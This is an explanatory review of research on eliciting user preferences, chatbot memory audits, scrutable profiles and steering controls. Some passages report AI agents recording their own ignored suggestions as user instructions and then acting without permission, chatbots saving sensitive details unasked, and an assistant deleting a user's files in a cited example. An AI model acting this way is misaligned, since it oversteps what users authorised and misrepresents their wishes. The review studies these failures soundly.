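| Moral reasoning | 28 situations in which someone wants to steal a loaf of bread | Writing a prompt |
| Validating email addresses | 54 addresses, as well formed or not | Writing a prompt |

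The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes with one method and then judged the test cases. Using only what each participant had written or answered, GPT-4 estimated the probability that she would say yes to each case. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if she said yes and 0.2 if she said no. Li and colleagues measured how far this score exceeded that of a model with no information about her, minute by minute, so a method rated higher if it improved the estimates sooner.

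Open-ended interviews beat the alternatives for articles and email addresses, but in moral reasoning they only matched prompts that people wrote themselves. The result for email addresses is tentative, because only the interviews built on invented examples were significantly better than asking nothing. With 20 to 30 people for each method and task, the experiment could easily have missed modest differences.

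Participants also rated how mentally demanding the process was, from 1 to 7. They found the interviews no harder than writing a prompt and generally easier, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. The model's questions could have influenced participants' views, so Li and colleagues compared how people who had talked to the model and people who had written prompts judged the test cases. The share who said yes to each case was similar in the two groups. This suggests that the model didn't push people in one general direction, but the comparison would not show whether it influenced some people one way and others the opposite way.

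### Noticing that there is something to ask

In these experiments, the researchers had decided beforehand that the system should ask. A chatbot told to "reply to this email" has to detect on its own that the request is underspecified. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which as many as 30% of chatbot conversations contained feedback on an answer. In about 35% of those cases, the user was rephrasing her request, presumably because the model had misread it. A clarifying question might have prevented some of those misreadings.

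In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) studied DITTO, a system that searches for decisions the user left open. One language model builds a small interface on request, such as a trip planner. A second model then looks for decisions that the first made without instruction, like the order of a list or an assumed weekly budget. It drops any that the user had specified or that follow convention, and marks the rest on the interface with a question, a set of alternatives or an editable value.

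When the researchers gave a model a catalogue of ways to ask, it sometimes picked an unsuitable question, such as one about the user's circumstances when the choice was about layout. It did better when it had to decide separately how broadly a change would affect the interface, how strongly to ask, and whether to ask before finishing the design.

Twelve people each used DITTO for three tasks. It showed them 330 marks, and they acted on 139, or 42%. When they rated the preferences involved, they said that 63% had occurred to them only when they saw the mark, so the questions were partly helping people form a view. Several participants complained about the quality of the questions. One said the system asked "too obvious things", and another wanted "better questions, not more questions".

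The earlier experiments show the effect of asking more clearly than this one does. GATE's interviews improved predictions of what people would say, and USERALIGN's comparisons led to answers that people liked more. Kim and colleagues didn't compare DITTO with a version that asks nothing, and they didn't measure whether the finished interfaces helped people with their tasks. None of the three studies tested how often an ordinary chatbot clarifies an ambiguous request without being instructed to ask. They also used tasks in which people's wishes differed, so they provide little evidence about the downsides of asking when a request is already clear.

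### When the user has reason to teach

In all these methods, the user waits for a question and answers it. She could also teach the system through her actions, though ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she won't. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a version in which she and the machine work together.

One model is a game between a human and a robot. The reward function depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. Both players act, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The robot can earn a high reward only if it learns θ, so the human has a reason to teach it and the robot has a reason to learn, including by asking.

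In one example, a robot helps a person make paperclips and staples. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each would be worth only 1.00. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an expected value of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50.

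| Her first move | Value of her items | Robot's response | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

One of each is her best opening whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). Someone acting alone would choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5. So the assumption behind ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fails even for a perfectly rational person when she knows the robot is learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations meant to teach.

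*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games and compares the two approaches in a simulated kitchen. A human and a robot prepare a meal together, each adding at most one ingredient per turn. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup but can't tell the robot which. They score 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise.

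The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. Under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a human who wants soup may add any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich may add meat or bread. If she adds bread, the robot still can't tell which meal she wants. In the cooperative solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have added tomatoes for soup. Across versions with different numbers of recipes, the cooperative pair always made the right meal, while the ordinary approach failed up to half the time.

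These results depend on assumptions about the human. She has to know her own reward function, which stays fixed throughout, and anticipate how the robot will interpret her. In the original method, she also has to act perfectly rationally, and the calculation assumes both players agreed on a joint plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. Malik and colleagues relax the requirement of perfect rationality. When the simulated human taught, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time on average, even if she made mistakes. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she wasn't. Malik and colleagues mention a very preliminary pilot in which people did seem to teach, but the comparison used only simulated humans.

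To influence what a writing assistant learns, a user might delete a draft she likes. She is also trying to teach the assistant, but this works only if it is designed to interpret her actions as teaching.

### Too many questions

The bit counts above also don't measure how people tire of questions. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, argue that constant questioning annoys people and pushes them into accepting the default. In their example, someone asks a voice assistant for the weather. Before answering, the weather app requests access to her contacts so that it can recommend itself to them. She is in a hurry and says yes, although she would rather not.

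As evidence, Serramia and colleagues cite research on cookie banners, which users ignored 70% of the time and clicked for privacy reasons only 10% of the time. But banners are an extreme case. Many hide the button for declining, as Serramia and colleagues note. Banners also interrupt people with a matter unrelated to what they came for, whereas a question about the length of an email is relevant to the task.

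However, asking loses its advantage if the user gets tired and answers carelessly. If our user answers correctly 90% of the time, the assistant learns 0.53 bits from each answer, but at 60% it learns only 0.03 bits. Once her accuracy falls to 73%, the assistant learns no more from asking her than from watching her choose a draft. An assistant that still assumes 90% accuracy will also become confident based on careless answers.

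Serramia and colleagues propose predicting most of a user's answers from those of other users with collaborative filtering, which shops use to recommend what similar customers bought. The system finds the users whose known preferences are most similar to hers and uses their preferences to fill in the ones it doesn't know. A strong prediction becomes a rule for her assistant, such as a ban on sharing her contacts, while a weak or neutral one produces no rule. The system still asks her directly about sensitive subjects, and it can repeat its predictions later to catch changes in her preferences.

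The proposal includes no experiment. It would reduce the number of questions, but it replaces them with passive inference, and someone with unusual tastes may have few similar users whose preferences the system can draw on. If most people's recorded preferences are defaults they accepted to dismiss a banner, the system will also predict that the user wants those defaults, which is the problem it is meant to solve.

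### Letting people adjust the asking

Kim and colleagues start from the idea that a system can ask in many ways, and that a question need not interrupt anyone. They distinguish six things a designer can vary:

- how finished the interface looks when it asks
- how noticeable the question is
- how much it asks at once
- how often it asks
- how strongly it presses for a reply
- how closely it ties the question to a particular part of the interface

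For example, showing the user a faintly tinted value that she can edit requires far less of her than asking a question that stops the work until she replies.

Their twelve participants gave some support to the worry about fatigue. They acted on 24% of marks the first time they saw them, and on only 13–15% of those that reappeared after being passed over, though these were presumably less interesting. But they acted on more of the marks that interrupted them (half) than of the quieter ones (37%), and found both kinds about equally welcome. They rated the marks they left alone about as welcome as the ones they used, at 3.97 and 3.98 out of 5. Some said that seeing an alternative confirmed that they liked what they already had.

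Kim and colleagues suggest that a system should adapt its questions to the person more than to the task. Differences between people accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome the questions felt, and differences between tasks accounted for 4%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 36 sessions divided among twelve people and three tasks, chance alone would produce figures of about 31% and 6%, and none of the tests reached statistical significance.

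A follow-up looked at whether people could have a lasting profile of how they like to be asked. Only three people took part, for three or four days each. DITTO estimated each person's profile from their first three sessions, used it to shape its questions from the fourth, and kept updating it. In a final interview, the researchers showed them their profiles as six sliders, and all three broadly recognised themselves. They preferred the idea of moving the sliders to ticking techniques on a list, and they wanted a single profile they could adjust for a particular job. One wanted more questions when the task involved research or personal data, and fewer when he would rather the system made the decisions.

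A study of three paid volunteers over a few days can't show whether people would still answer carefully after months of questions. Their sessions do suggest a reason to let users set how often a system asks, instead of only estimating it from their clicks. A participant's earlier sessions were little help in predicting whether she would act on a mark, but more help in predicting whether she would be glad to see it. One participant acted on only about half of the marks she saw and still found them reassuring, because she could see what the system was deciding. If DITTO had treated each unanswered question as a sign of annoyance, it would have stopped showing her marks she wanted to see.

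## How can users see and correct what a system has concluded about them?

Memory is a chatbot feature that keeps information about a user from earlier conversations and uses it in later ones. It combines inference with steering because the chatbot selects most of this information from ordinary conversation, and the user can read, correct or delete at least some of it.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) divides the memory process into writing, retrieval and action. Suppose a user on a train asks a chatbot to keep an email reply short because she is typing on her phone. The chatbot saves the entry "User prefers short emails". Weeks later, she asks for help with a letter to her landlord. The chatbot retrieves the entry because it looks relevant, acts on it and writes only four sentences. The entry left out the circumstances of her request, and the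 chatbot then applied a remark about one email to a formal letter. To correct this, she has to know that the entry exists.

In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, the model wrote entries during a conversation by sending sentences to an internal tool called "bio", which stored them separately from the chat. Users' exported data included these entries and the messages before them, so researchers could check what ChatGPT had saved and why.

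### Who asked for the entries?

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from 65 people, an average of about 32 each. They were among 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, who requested copies of their chat histories under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them.

To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for expressions such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". They found one before 84 entries, or 4%, and counted the other 96% as started by ChatGPT.

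This search misses requests that use other words. "From now on, sign my emails with just my initials" contains none of the listed expressions, though the user clearly means it to last. The search also misses a request the user made two messages earlier. The example expressions are all English, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The search can also match messages that aren't lasting requests, such as "Save me some time and just give me the answer", which contains "save".

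The true share of unrequested entries is therefore probably somewhat below 96%, but it would be as low as 50% only if the search had missed about eleven requests for every one it found.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, ran a similar check on 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted near matches to catch typos and variant spellings. After reading 200 messages, they chose an 80% similarity threshold because looser matching flagged casual questions, such as whether ChatGPT remembered the news. They found a command before 4.64% of updates and classified the other 95.36% as automatic.

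The wider search hardly changed the result, so language and spelling probably don't explain it. But both searches only find requests that explicitly mention remembering, so they would miss the request about initials.

Neither audit shows how many entries users would have objected to. Zaman and Hoque say their result contradicts OpenAI's claim that users are in control, although OpenAI's documentation also said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. OpenAI's explanations are inconsistent. A short article, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, describes saved memories as details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, while a longer one, *Memory in ChatGPT*, also includes details that ChatGPT saves as useful context. A user who read only the short article would misunderstand where most entries come from.

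### What ChatGPT saved

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries. It labeled 28% as containing personal data, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity, and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health and religion. The legal definition of personal data is broader than these labels suggest, since it covers any information about an identifiable person. The labels are also rough, since they matched the researchers' own labels 74% of the time on average in a sample of 100 entries.

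OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details such as health unless the user asked. Yet about 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) contained sensitive data, and the search found only 84 requests of any kind. Even if all 84 had concerned sensitive data, about 60 of the sensitive entries would have had no detected request.

GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of entries, and agreed with the researchers on this category 93% of the time. One published example recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But most of the psychological information is the kind a memory feature is meant to keep. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, and that category includes ordinary preferences and goals, so "prefers short emails" would count. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries.

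Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories were grounded in what users had written. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's full history, including earlier memories. When they compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the average was 47%.

Word overlap is a weak test of accuracy. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. The band's name counts as a match, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else. In a more informative check, GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's full history and rated 77% as directly stated or fairly summarised, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some entries were rated too low because ChatGPT had drawn on uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. If the remaining errors were spread evenly across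 users, someone with 32 entries would have up to three that were weakly supported or unsupported.

Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of memory entries disclosed health information, but most of those contained only details such as age, gender or occupation. Their separate risk scores put 82% of all entries at the lowest level, which their scoring rules define as containing no personal health data. These results can't both be right, and the scores imply that closer to 18% of entries disclosed health information. The highest-risk material was about as common in memory entries as in conversations, at about 3.6% of each.

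In one of the paper's examples, which have identifying details altered, ChatGPT recorded a cough that someone had asked about as a persistent condition. A cough can clear up within weeks, but the entry stays until it is removed.

One way to reduce the risk is to reword a message before the chatbot can save anything from it. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield that suggests less personal wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test with about 36 messages, two of the researchers judged at least 96% of the rewrites more private and found that 87–91% still got a useful answer. The user loses some personalisation because the chatbot no longer learns that the question is about her.

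### From a list of entries to a summary

Both audits cover a kind of memory that ChatGPT no longer uses by default. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, explains that saved entries went stale. If a user mentioned a July trip to Singapore, ChatGPT might still assume in September that she was there. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a background process that learns from many past conversations, and in 2026 it rebuilt memory around this process. The new version can change "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" without anyone editing it.

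Users can review a summary of what the new system has concluded about them. OpenAI tested whether the system recalls facts, follows preferences and stays up to date, and reports improvements. None of these tests measures whether a user can find and correct a mistake in the summary.

The change has also made outside checks harder. Zaman and Hoque note that individual entries are no longer visible by default, although users can switch back to the older version. As far as they could tell, data exports no longer include the entries either, so researchers can't simply repeat the audits on the new system.

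Some people had been using the list to control the system. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user says the entries had served as a "lightweight configuration layer". One complaint doesn't show how many others feel the same. But a person who wrote an entry as an instruction has good reason to object when software blends it into a summary that it keeps revising.

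### What users can view, edit and switch off

Claude now saves topics while users chat, and they can open each one as a short file, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Google gives some users a summary of what Gemini has learned about them, which Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes in detail. The table compares the main controls, some of which depend on the user's plan and region.

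| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read | A summary, and sources under some answers; a list of entries in the older version | A list of topics, each of which she can open | A summary in categories, for paying users in the US |
| How she can correct it | Type a correction, or edit a saved entry | Edit or delete a topic, or tell Claude in a chat | Rewrite or delete any line, or describe the change |
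| What switching memory off does | Keeps past chats, which ChatGPT may learn from if she switches it on again | Pausing keeps the topics; resetting deletes them for good | Stops new memories but keeps old ones |
| What deleting a chat does | Leaves any separate saved memory made from it | Leaves any topics made from it | Removes that chat from the material used for personalisation |

By default, Claude doesn't save information about health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity, which it treats as sensitive. A user who would rather not keep explaining her gluten allergy can allow Claude to save sensitive information, and she then sees a notice each time it does. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists some information that Claude never saves, even on request, including government ID numbers and immigration status.

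For everything else, Claude saves to memory on its own as well as on request. This makes Zaman and Hoque's description out of date, since they describe Claude's memory as relying mainly on material that users manage themselves.

Deleting a conclusion often takes more than one step. Suppose our user finds "prefers short emails" in ChatGPT's saved entries and deletes it. The conversation from the train is still in her history, and ChatGPT may draw on it again. OpenAI tells users who want to remove the information completely to delete the entry and the original chat, then check the summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Google similarly tells Gemini users to start by deleting every chat that contains the information they want removed.

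Under the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed it from what Claude remembered. Now the topics in memory remain, so users who want to remove that information have to delete the topics as well as the chat. Deleting only the topic leaves the chat, and on paid plans Claude can search past chats through a separate feature with its own switch.

ChatGPT also offers "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete its source. The option would suit someone who is tired of hearing about a former partner. It is less suitable for correcting a mistake. If the chatbot has wrongly concluded that a user likes short emails and then stops mentioning it, she can't tell whether it has also stopped shortening her emails.

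### An unanswered suggestion becomes a preference

An entry can also be wrong about who said something. Suppose the assistant offers, "I'll keep your emails under 100 words from now on," and our user ignores this and asks for the weather in Leeds. If the assistant saves "User wants emails under 100 words", it has recorded its own suggestion as her instruction. When she reads the entry months later, she may well assume she asked for the limit.

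Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents make this mistake. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining future sales pitches without asking the user. In one version of the history the user accepts, and in another she moves on without responding. Other versions omit the proposal, revise it or limit it to certain situations. They placed these exchanges in synthetic histories of 18 sessions over several months. Later, the same sales pitch arrives. The agent should decline it if she accepted the arrangement, and ask her if she didn't.

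They scored the two versions as a pair, and an agent earned a point only if it made the right choice in both. An agent that always asks would score zero, and so would one that always acts. An agent that ignored the user's response and randomly chose to act half the time would score about 0.25. Across four language models and six arrangements for memory, including one that supplied the complete history, the best score was 0.23.

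The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with the memory systems they normally use.

| Agent and model | Score on pairs | Rise in acting on ignored proposals with memory on | Saved ignored proposals recorded as confirmed or as facts about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 0.21 | 14 points | 97% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 0.13 | 11 points | 98% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 0.17 | 6 points | 86% |
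| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 0.06 | 4 points | 100% |

The last column covers only the ignored proposals that the agents saved, so it doesn't mean that they turned nearly every ignored proposal into a preference. The histories were synthetic and the agents' actions were simulated. Still, the pattern held for both agents and both models, and memory made each of them more likely to act without permission.

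Real conversations are harder to interpret than these scenarios. In WildChat, Chen and colleagues found that users didn't take up 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41% implicitly, for example by carrying on as though they had agreed. The agents treated implicit acceptance and no response much alike. A user who carries on with a 100-word draft may have accepted that length for one email without agreeing to it for every later one.

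### Keeping the evidence with the conclusion

An entry that recorded its origin would be easier to correct. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has argued since the 1990s for scrutable user models, which let people see what a system has concluded about them, why, and how it uses those conclusions. Her 1995 paper, *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling*, describes software that stores the evidence for each conclusion and the source of that evidence. In later work by Kay and her colleagues, the system collected evidence as it arrived and calculated a value only when a program needed one.

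Under this approach, the writing assistant would not overwrite its record of our user's preferred length each time it learned something. It would keep a list:

- She kept three short drafts (observed, on her phone).
- She wrote, "I like long drafts, but I was on a train" (stated by her).
- It offered to stay under 100 words, and she didn't answer (its own suggestion).

A program that needs a length then applies a rule for combining the evidence. If the rule gives statements more weight than observations, the program concludes that she likes long drafts. If the rule just counts the pieces of evidence, the program concludes the opposite. She could correct the assistant by removing a piece of evidence or choosing a different rule, and she would know what she had changed.

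The extra detail takes time to read. With 32 entries and several pieces of evidence for each, she would have to work through a hundred items or more. A designer could show the conclusion first and the evidence only when she asks for it, or draw attention to conclusions that rest entirely on the system's own suggestions.

### Profiles written in words

Recommendation systems usually represent a user as a long list of numbers that she cannot read. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing these numbers with short descriptions in ordinary language. A description can also include conditions, such as "short emails when I'm travelling, full detail in reports". A single average, like the one UPSHIFT computes from a user's corrections, could cancel out the difference between these preferences.

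A text profile gives users control only if the recommender bases its recommendations on it. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendation* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called LACE that does this. LACE describes the documents a person has read with a small set of readable concepts, such as "machine translation". It learns from those documents what each concept means for that person, then recommends new documents by comparing them with the person's concepts. Removing a concept from the profile therefore changes the recommendations. In a user study, participants improved their recommendations by editing their profiles.

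Even in LACE, users can't see part of their profile. LACE stores each concept as a label plus a list of numbers learned from the person's own reading. Two researchers might both see "machine translation" in their profiles and get different recommendations, because one has read mostly about rare languages and the other about speed. They can keep or delete the label, but they can't see how the numbers behind it differ.

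### A dashboard for a chatbot's assumptions

A chatbot with no saved memory can still infer things about the person it is talking to, and those inferences exist only as activations inside the model. For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues (2024) built an interface that displays four of them: the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their prototype used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose activations researchers can read.

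They began by having language models write conversations in which the user had a known attribute, for example a college education. They ran these conversations through the chatbot and recorded its activations. Then they trained a probe for each category, which is a simple classifier that estimates an attribute from the activations *h*:

P(college education) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If a probe this simple can predict an attribute in new conversations, the activations contain information about that attribute.

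During a chat, the dashboard runs the probes and shows their current estimates beside the conversation. A user might see the estimate of her education rise after she uses a technical term. If she disagrees, she can set the attribute herself. The software then adds a multiple of a learned direction to the activations while the model writes its next answers. UPSHIFT does much the same, except that here the user chooses the change.

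The designers trained separate probes for reading the attributes and controlling them, because the probes that were most accurate at reading the attributes were not the most effective at changing the model's answers. A model's activations can contain information that doesn't have much effect on what it writes.

Nineteen people then tried the chatbot without the dashboard, with the estimates displayed, and with both the estimates and the controls. They appreciated seeing the estimates and felt more in control. By changing an attribute and comparing the answers, some discovered biased behaviour that would have been hard to notice in a single answer. The study was small and relied largely on people's impressions, so it doesn't show whether they would keep using the dashboard or whether their corrections led to better answers. The dashboard's four attributes also leave out most of what a user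 might want to correct, such as the length of her emails.

In their work on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues asked the model to put its assumptions into words, which avoids a fixed list of attributes. A display using this method could show our user "assumes you want reassurance" and let her object. But the model's description of its assumptions is also generated text, so it may be plausible without being accurate.

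### Does the readable version drive the behaviour?

A user can test whether an entry she can read affects the system's behaviour by changing that entry and keeping everything else the same. Our user could ask for the same 20 emails before and after deleting "prefers short emails". If the average length rises from 90 words to 160, the entry was keeping the emails short. If it rises only to 92, something else is keeping them short. In that case, she could repeat the requests in a temporary chat that uses no memory. An average of 90 words would suggest that the model writes short emails by default, while 160 would suggest that something else it has stored about her is responsible.

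OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details and that the sources displayed under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. The effects of personalisation on sycophancy also make a mismatch likely between what users see and what shapes the answers, since some models became more agreeable even after conversations that had nothing to do with the user.

Correcting a model in words doesn't always replace what it has inferred. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, gave language models synthetic conversations containing stereotypical cues about a user's background, then examined the models' activations and their answers to questions about the user. For several groups, the inferred identity persisted even after the user had stated a different one. Adjusting the activations with a probe moved the models towards the stated identity.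 A user's settings could therefore contain a correct memory entry while the model still acted partly on the stereotype.

Cheng and colleagues showed, by adjusting a model's activations, that its verbalised assumptions have some influence on its answers. But making a model assume that the user wanted objectivity backfired, so a switch labelled "assume I want objectivity" could make the answers worse, and the user would have little reason to suspect it.

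Chen and colleagues' experiment on ignored proposals shows that an agent may fail to act on even an accurate record. When they gave agents the complete history, 71% of the errors occurred even though the necessary evidence was available. Explicitly noting whether the user had accepted each proposal helped, raising one model's score from 0.07 to 0.41, but the agents still made many mistakes.

They got more consistent results by making the software check a ledger before acting. Their Grounding Layer records each arrangement in the ledger, along with who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and the dialogue that supports this. Before an agent takes a consequential action, such as sending a message, fixed rules compare the action with the ledger. With one memory system, the share of unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8% for Qwen and from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek.

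These checks work because a single action, such as declining a sales pitch, is easy to stop. But a preference for short emails affects every sentence the assistant writes, so there is no single step for a rule to block. Chen and colleagues also wrote the ledger for software to use, and didn't test whether people could find and correct a mistake in it.

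## How can users set an AI's behaviour directly?

A user who finds "prefers short emails" among a chatbot's memories can delete the entry, but deleting it doesn't tell the chatbot what she wants instead. She can specify that by writing an instruction, choosing a preset or moving a slider. With each method, she has to express what she wants in a form the system accepts, then judge whether the result is what she meant.

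Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who writes about design, named these two difficulties long before chatbots. The gulf of execution is the gap between a person's goal and the input that would achieve it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what a system displays and the person's understanding of its current state. In a word processor, our user crosses the first gulf when she works out how to delete a paragraph, and the second when she sees that the paragraph is gone.

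Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, adapt Norman's idea to AI. In a traditional program, the user picks each operation. With an AI system, she describes an outcome and the system picks the operations. They therefore set designers three objectives:

- **Specification alignment:** the user and the system agree on what to do.
- **Process alignment:** they agree on how to do it.
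- **Evaluation alignment:** the system helps her check and understand the result.

Their running example is a user who tells a coding assistant, "Write a TODO app." The request doesn't specify the programming language, the platform or the features. To agree on what to do, the assistant can propose a JavaScript and HTML app that lets people add and delete items, and the user can ask for due dates too. To agree on how to do it, the assistant can list the software libraries and coding style it plans to use. The user may also want to write part of the code herself, to learn. To help her check the result, the assistant can run the app in a sealed-off test environment, add comments to the code or draw a diagram of its parts.

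Agreeing on what the AI should do mainly concerns Norman's gulf of execution, and checking the result concerns his gulf of evaluation. Agreeing on how the AI should do it involves both, because a user who can see the steps can change them and use them to judge the outcome.

The assistant can start before settling every detail. Terry and colleagues recommend acting first when mistakes are easy to fix, and confirming first when an action is expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo. A 90-word email draft is easy to replace. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, gives an example of a more serious mistake, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all her files.

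The three objectives come from a conceptual paper with no experiment of its own, but they help show which difficulty each way of steering removes. The table compares five ways of steering, using the writing assistant as an example.

| Means | What the user does | What changes in the system | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Types "keep my emails under 100 words" | The text in the model's prompt | She has to know what to ask for, and the model may interpret her words differently |
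| Personality preset | Picks a label such as "Professional" | Typically, the prompt, which gains instructions the company wrote | One label changes several traits at once |
| Slider | Moves "formality" up or down | The prompt, or the model's activations | Other qualities of the text may change too |
| Example-based correction | Marks drafts as good or bad, or supplies a sample | The examples in the prompt, or the data that trains a small model | The system may learn the wrong feature of the examples |
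| Editable plan | Changes the steps before the system carries them out | The input to the next stage of the work | The finished work may depart from the plan |

### Agreeing on what to do

Unlike menus and icons, an empty text box doesn't show people what a program can do, so they have to notice what is wrong with a draft, put it into words and predict how the model will interpret those words. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), a paper on controls for writing tools, discusses research on these difficulties. One study, by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, found that people without AI expertise relied on fragile strategies and folk theories of how the model worked. Another, by Subramonyam and colleagues, describes a "gulf of envisioning", in which people struggle to picture what a model could produce and so can't ask for it.

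People may also get a decent result quickly and then get stuck. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which people designing chatbots with prompts often met about 80% of their goals but had great difficulty with the rest.

Some products help users word their prompts. Terry and colleagues describe two such commands in Midjourney, an image generator. "Describe" takes a picture the user uploads and returns four prompts that might produce something like it. "Shorten" shows which words in a user's prompt had the most influence. Both commands help users learn how to prompt the system without changing the system.

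Presets let users adjust an AI's behaviour without writing instructions. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT users could choose personalities such as Professional, Candid, Quirky and Efficient, and separately adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. Anthropic introduced styles for Claude in November 2024, including Formal, Concise and Explanatory, and let users create their own from samples of their writing. Companies often revise these menus, and OpenAI renamed its first presets within about three months.

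A preset is quick to choose, but our user has to guess what it includes. "Efficient" might give her the short emails she wants but also remove the greetings she likes. She could add an instruction to keep the greetings, but she would then have to check several drafts to see whether the model follows her instruction or the preset.

### Labels, rules and prompts compared

Wang and colleagues tested three ways of telling a system what to do. They recruited 37 people with little knowledge of programming, mostly undergraduates at two US universities, and asked them to imagine that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant built personal filters to remove unwanted comments, with 15 minutes for each method, in random order:

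- **Labelling examples.** The participant marked comments "Keep" or "Remove", and a simple statistical model learned from the marks, using active learning to choose which comments she labelled next.
- **Writing rules.** She listed phrases that a comment had to contain for the filter to remove it, and any exceptions. The software suggested similar phrases and spelling variants.
- **Prompting.** She described the unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if she liked, and a version of GPT-4 applied the description.

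Each participant had already sorted 100 other comments by hand, so the researchers could compare each filter's decisions with hers. Recall is the share of the comments she wanted removed that the filter removed. Precision is the share of the comments the filter removed that she wanted removed. F1 combines the two, and accuracy is the share of all 100 comments on which the filter's decision matched hers. The table shows the average differences after 15 minutes.

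| Comparison | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus rules | +0.23 (significant) | −0.02 | +0.11 (significant) | 0.00 |
| Prompts minus labels | +0.21 (significant) | +0.07 | +0.14 (significant) | 0.00 |
| Rules minus labels | −0.03 | +0.10 (significant) | +0.04 | 0.00 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from F1 scores that prompting performed best, but the prompts and the rules were equally accurate. Participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments on average, so the prompts caught roughly eight more of them than the rules did. Since accuracy was the same, the prompts must also have removed roughly eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. That trade-off might suit a person who receives threats but not someone who wants to hear from her critics.

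Prompting was also the fastest method. Participants using it reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average, but then made little progress. Filters built from rules and labels started lower and kept improving. The 15 minutes excluded time spent waiting for the software to compute, which affected prompting and labelling, so prompting would look somewhat slower if that time were counted.

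Participants got stuck because they couldn't convey fine distinctions. One couldn't get the model to separate mild insults from serious attacks. Another couldn't explain why her filter had removed the comment "Jessica is the best". A third pasted in a comment she didn't want, and the filter still let it through. To regain control, some wrote prompts that worked like rules, such as a list of insults to remove, and others filled their prompts with examples.

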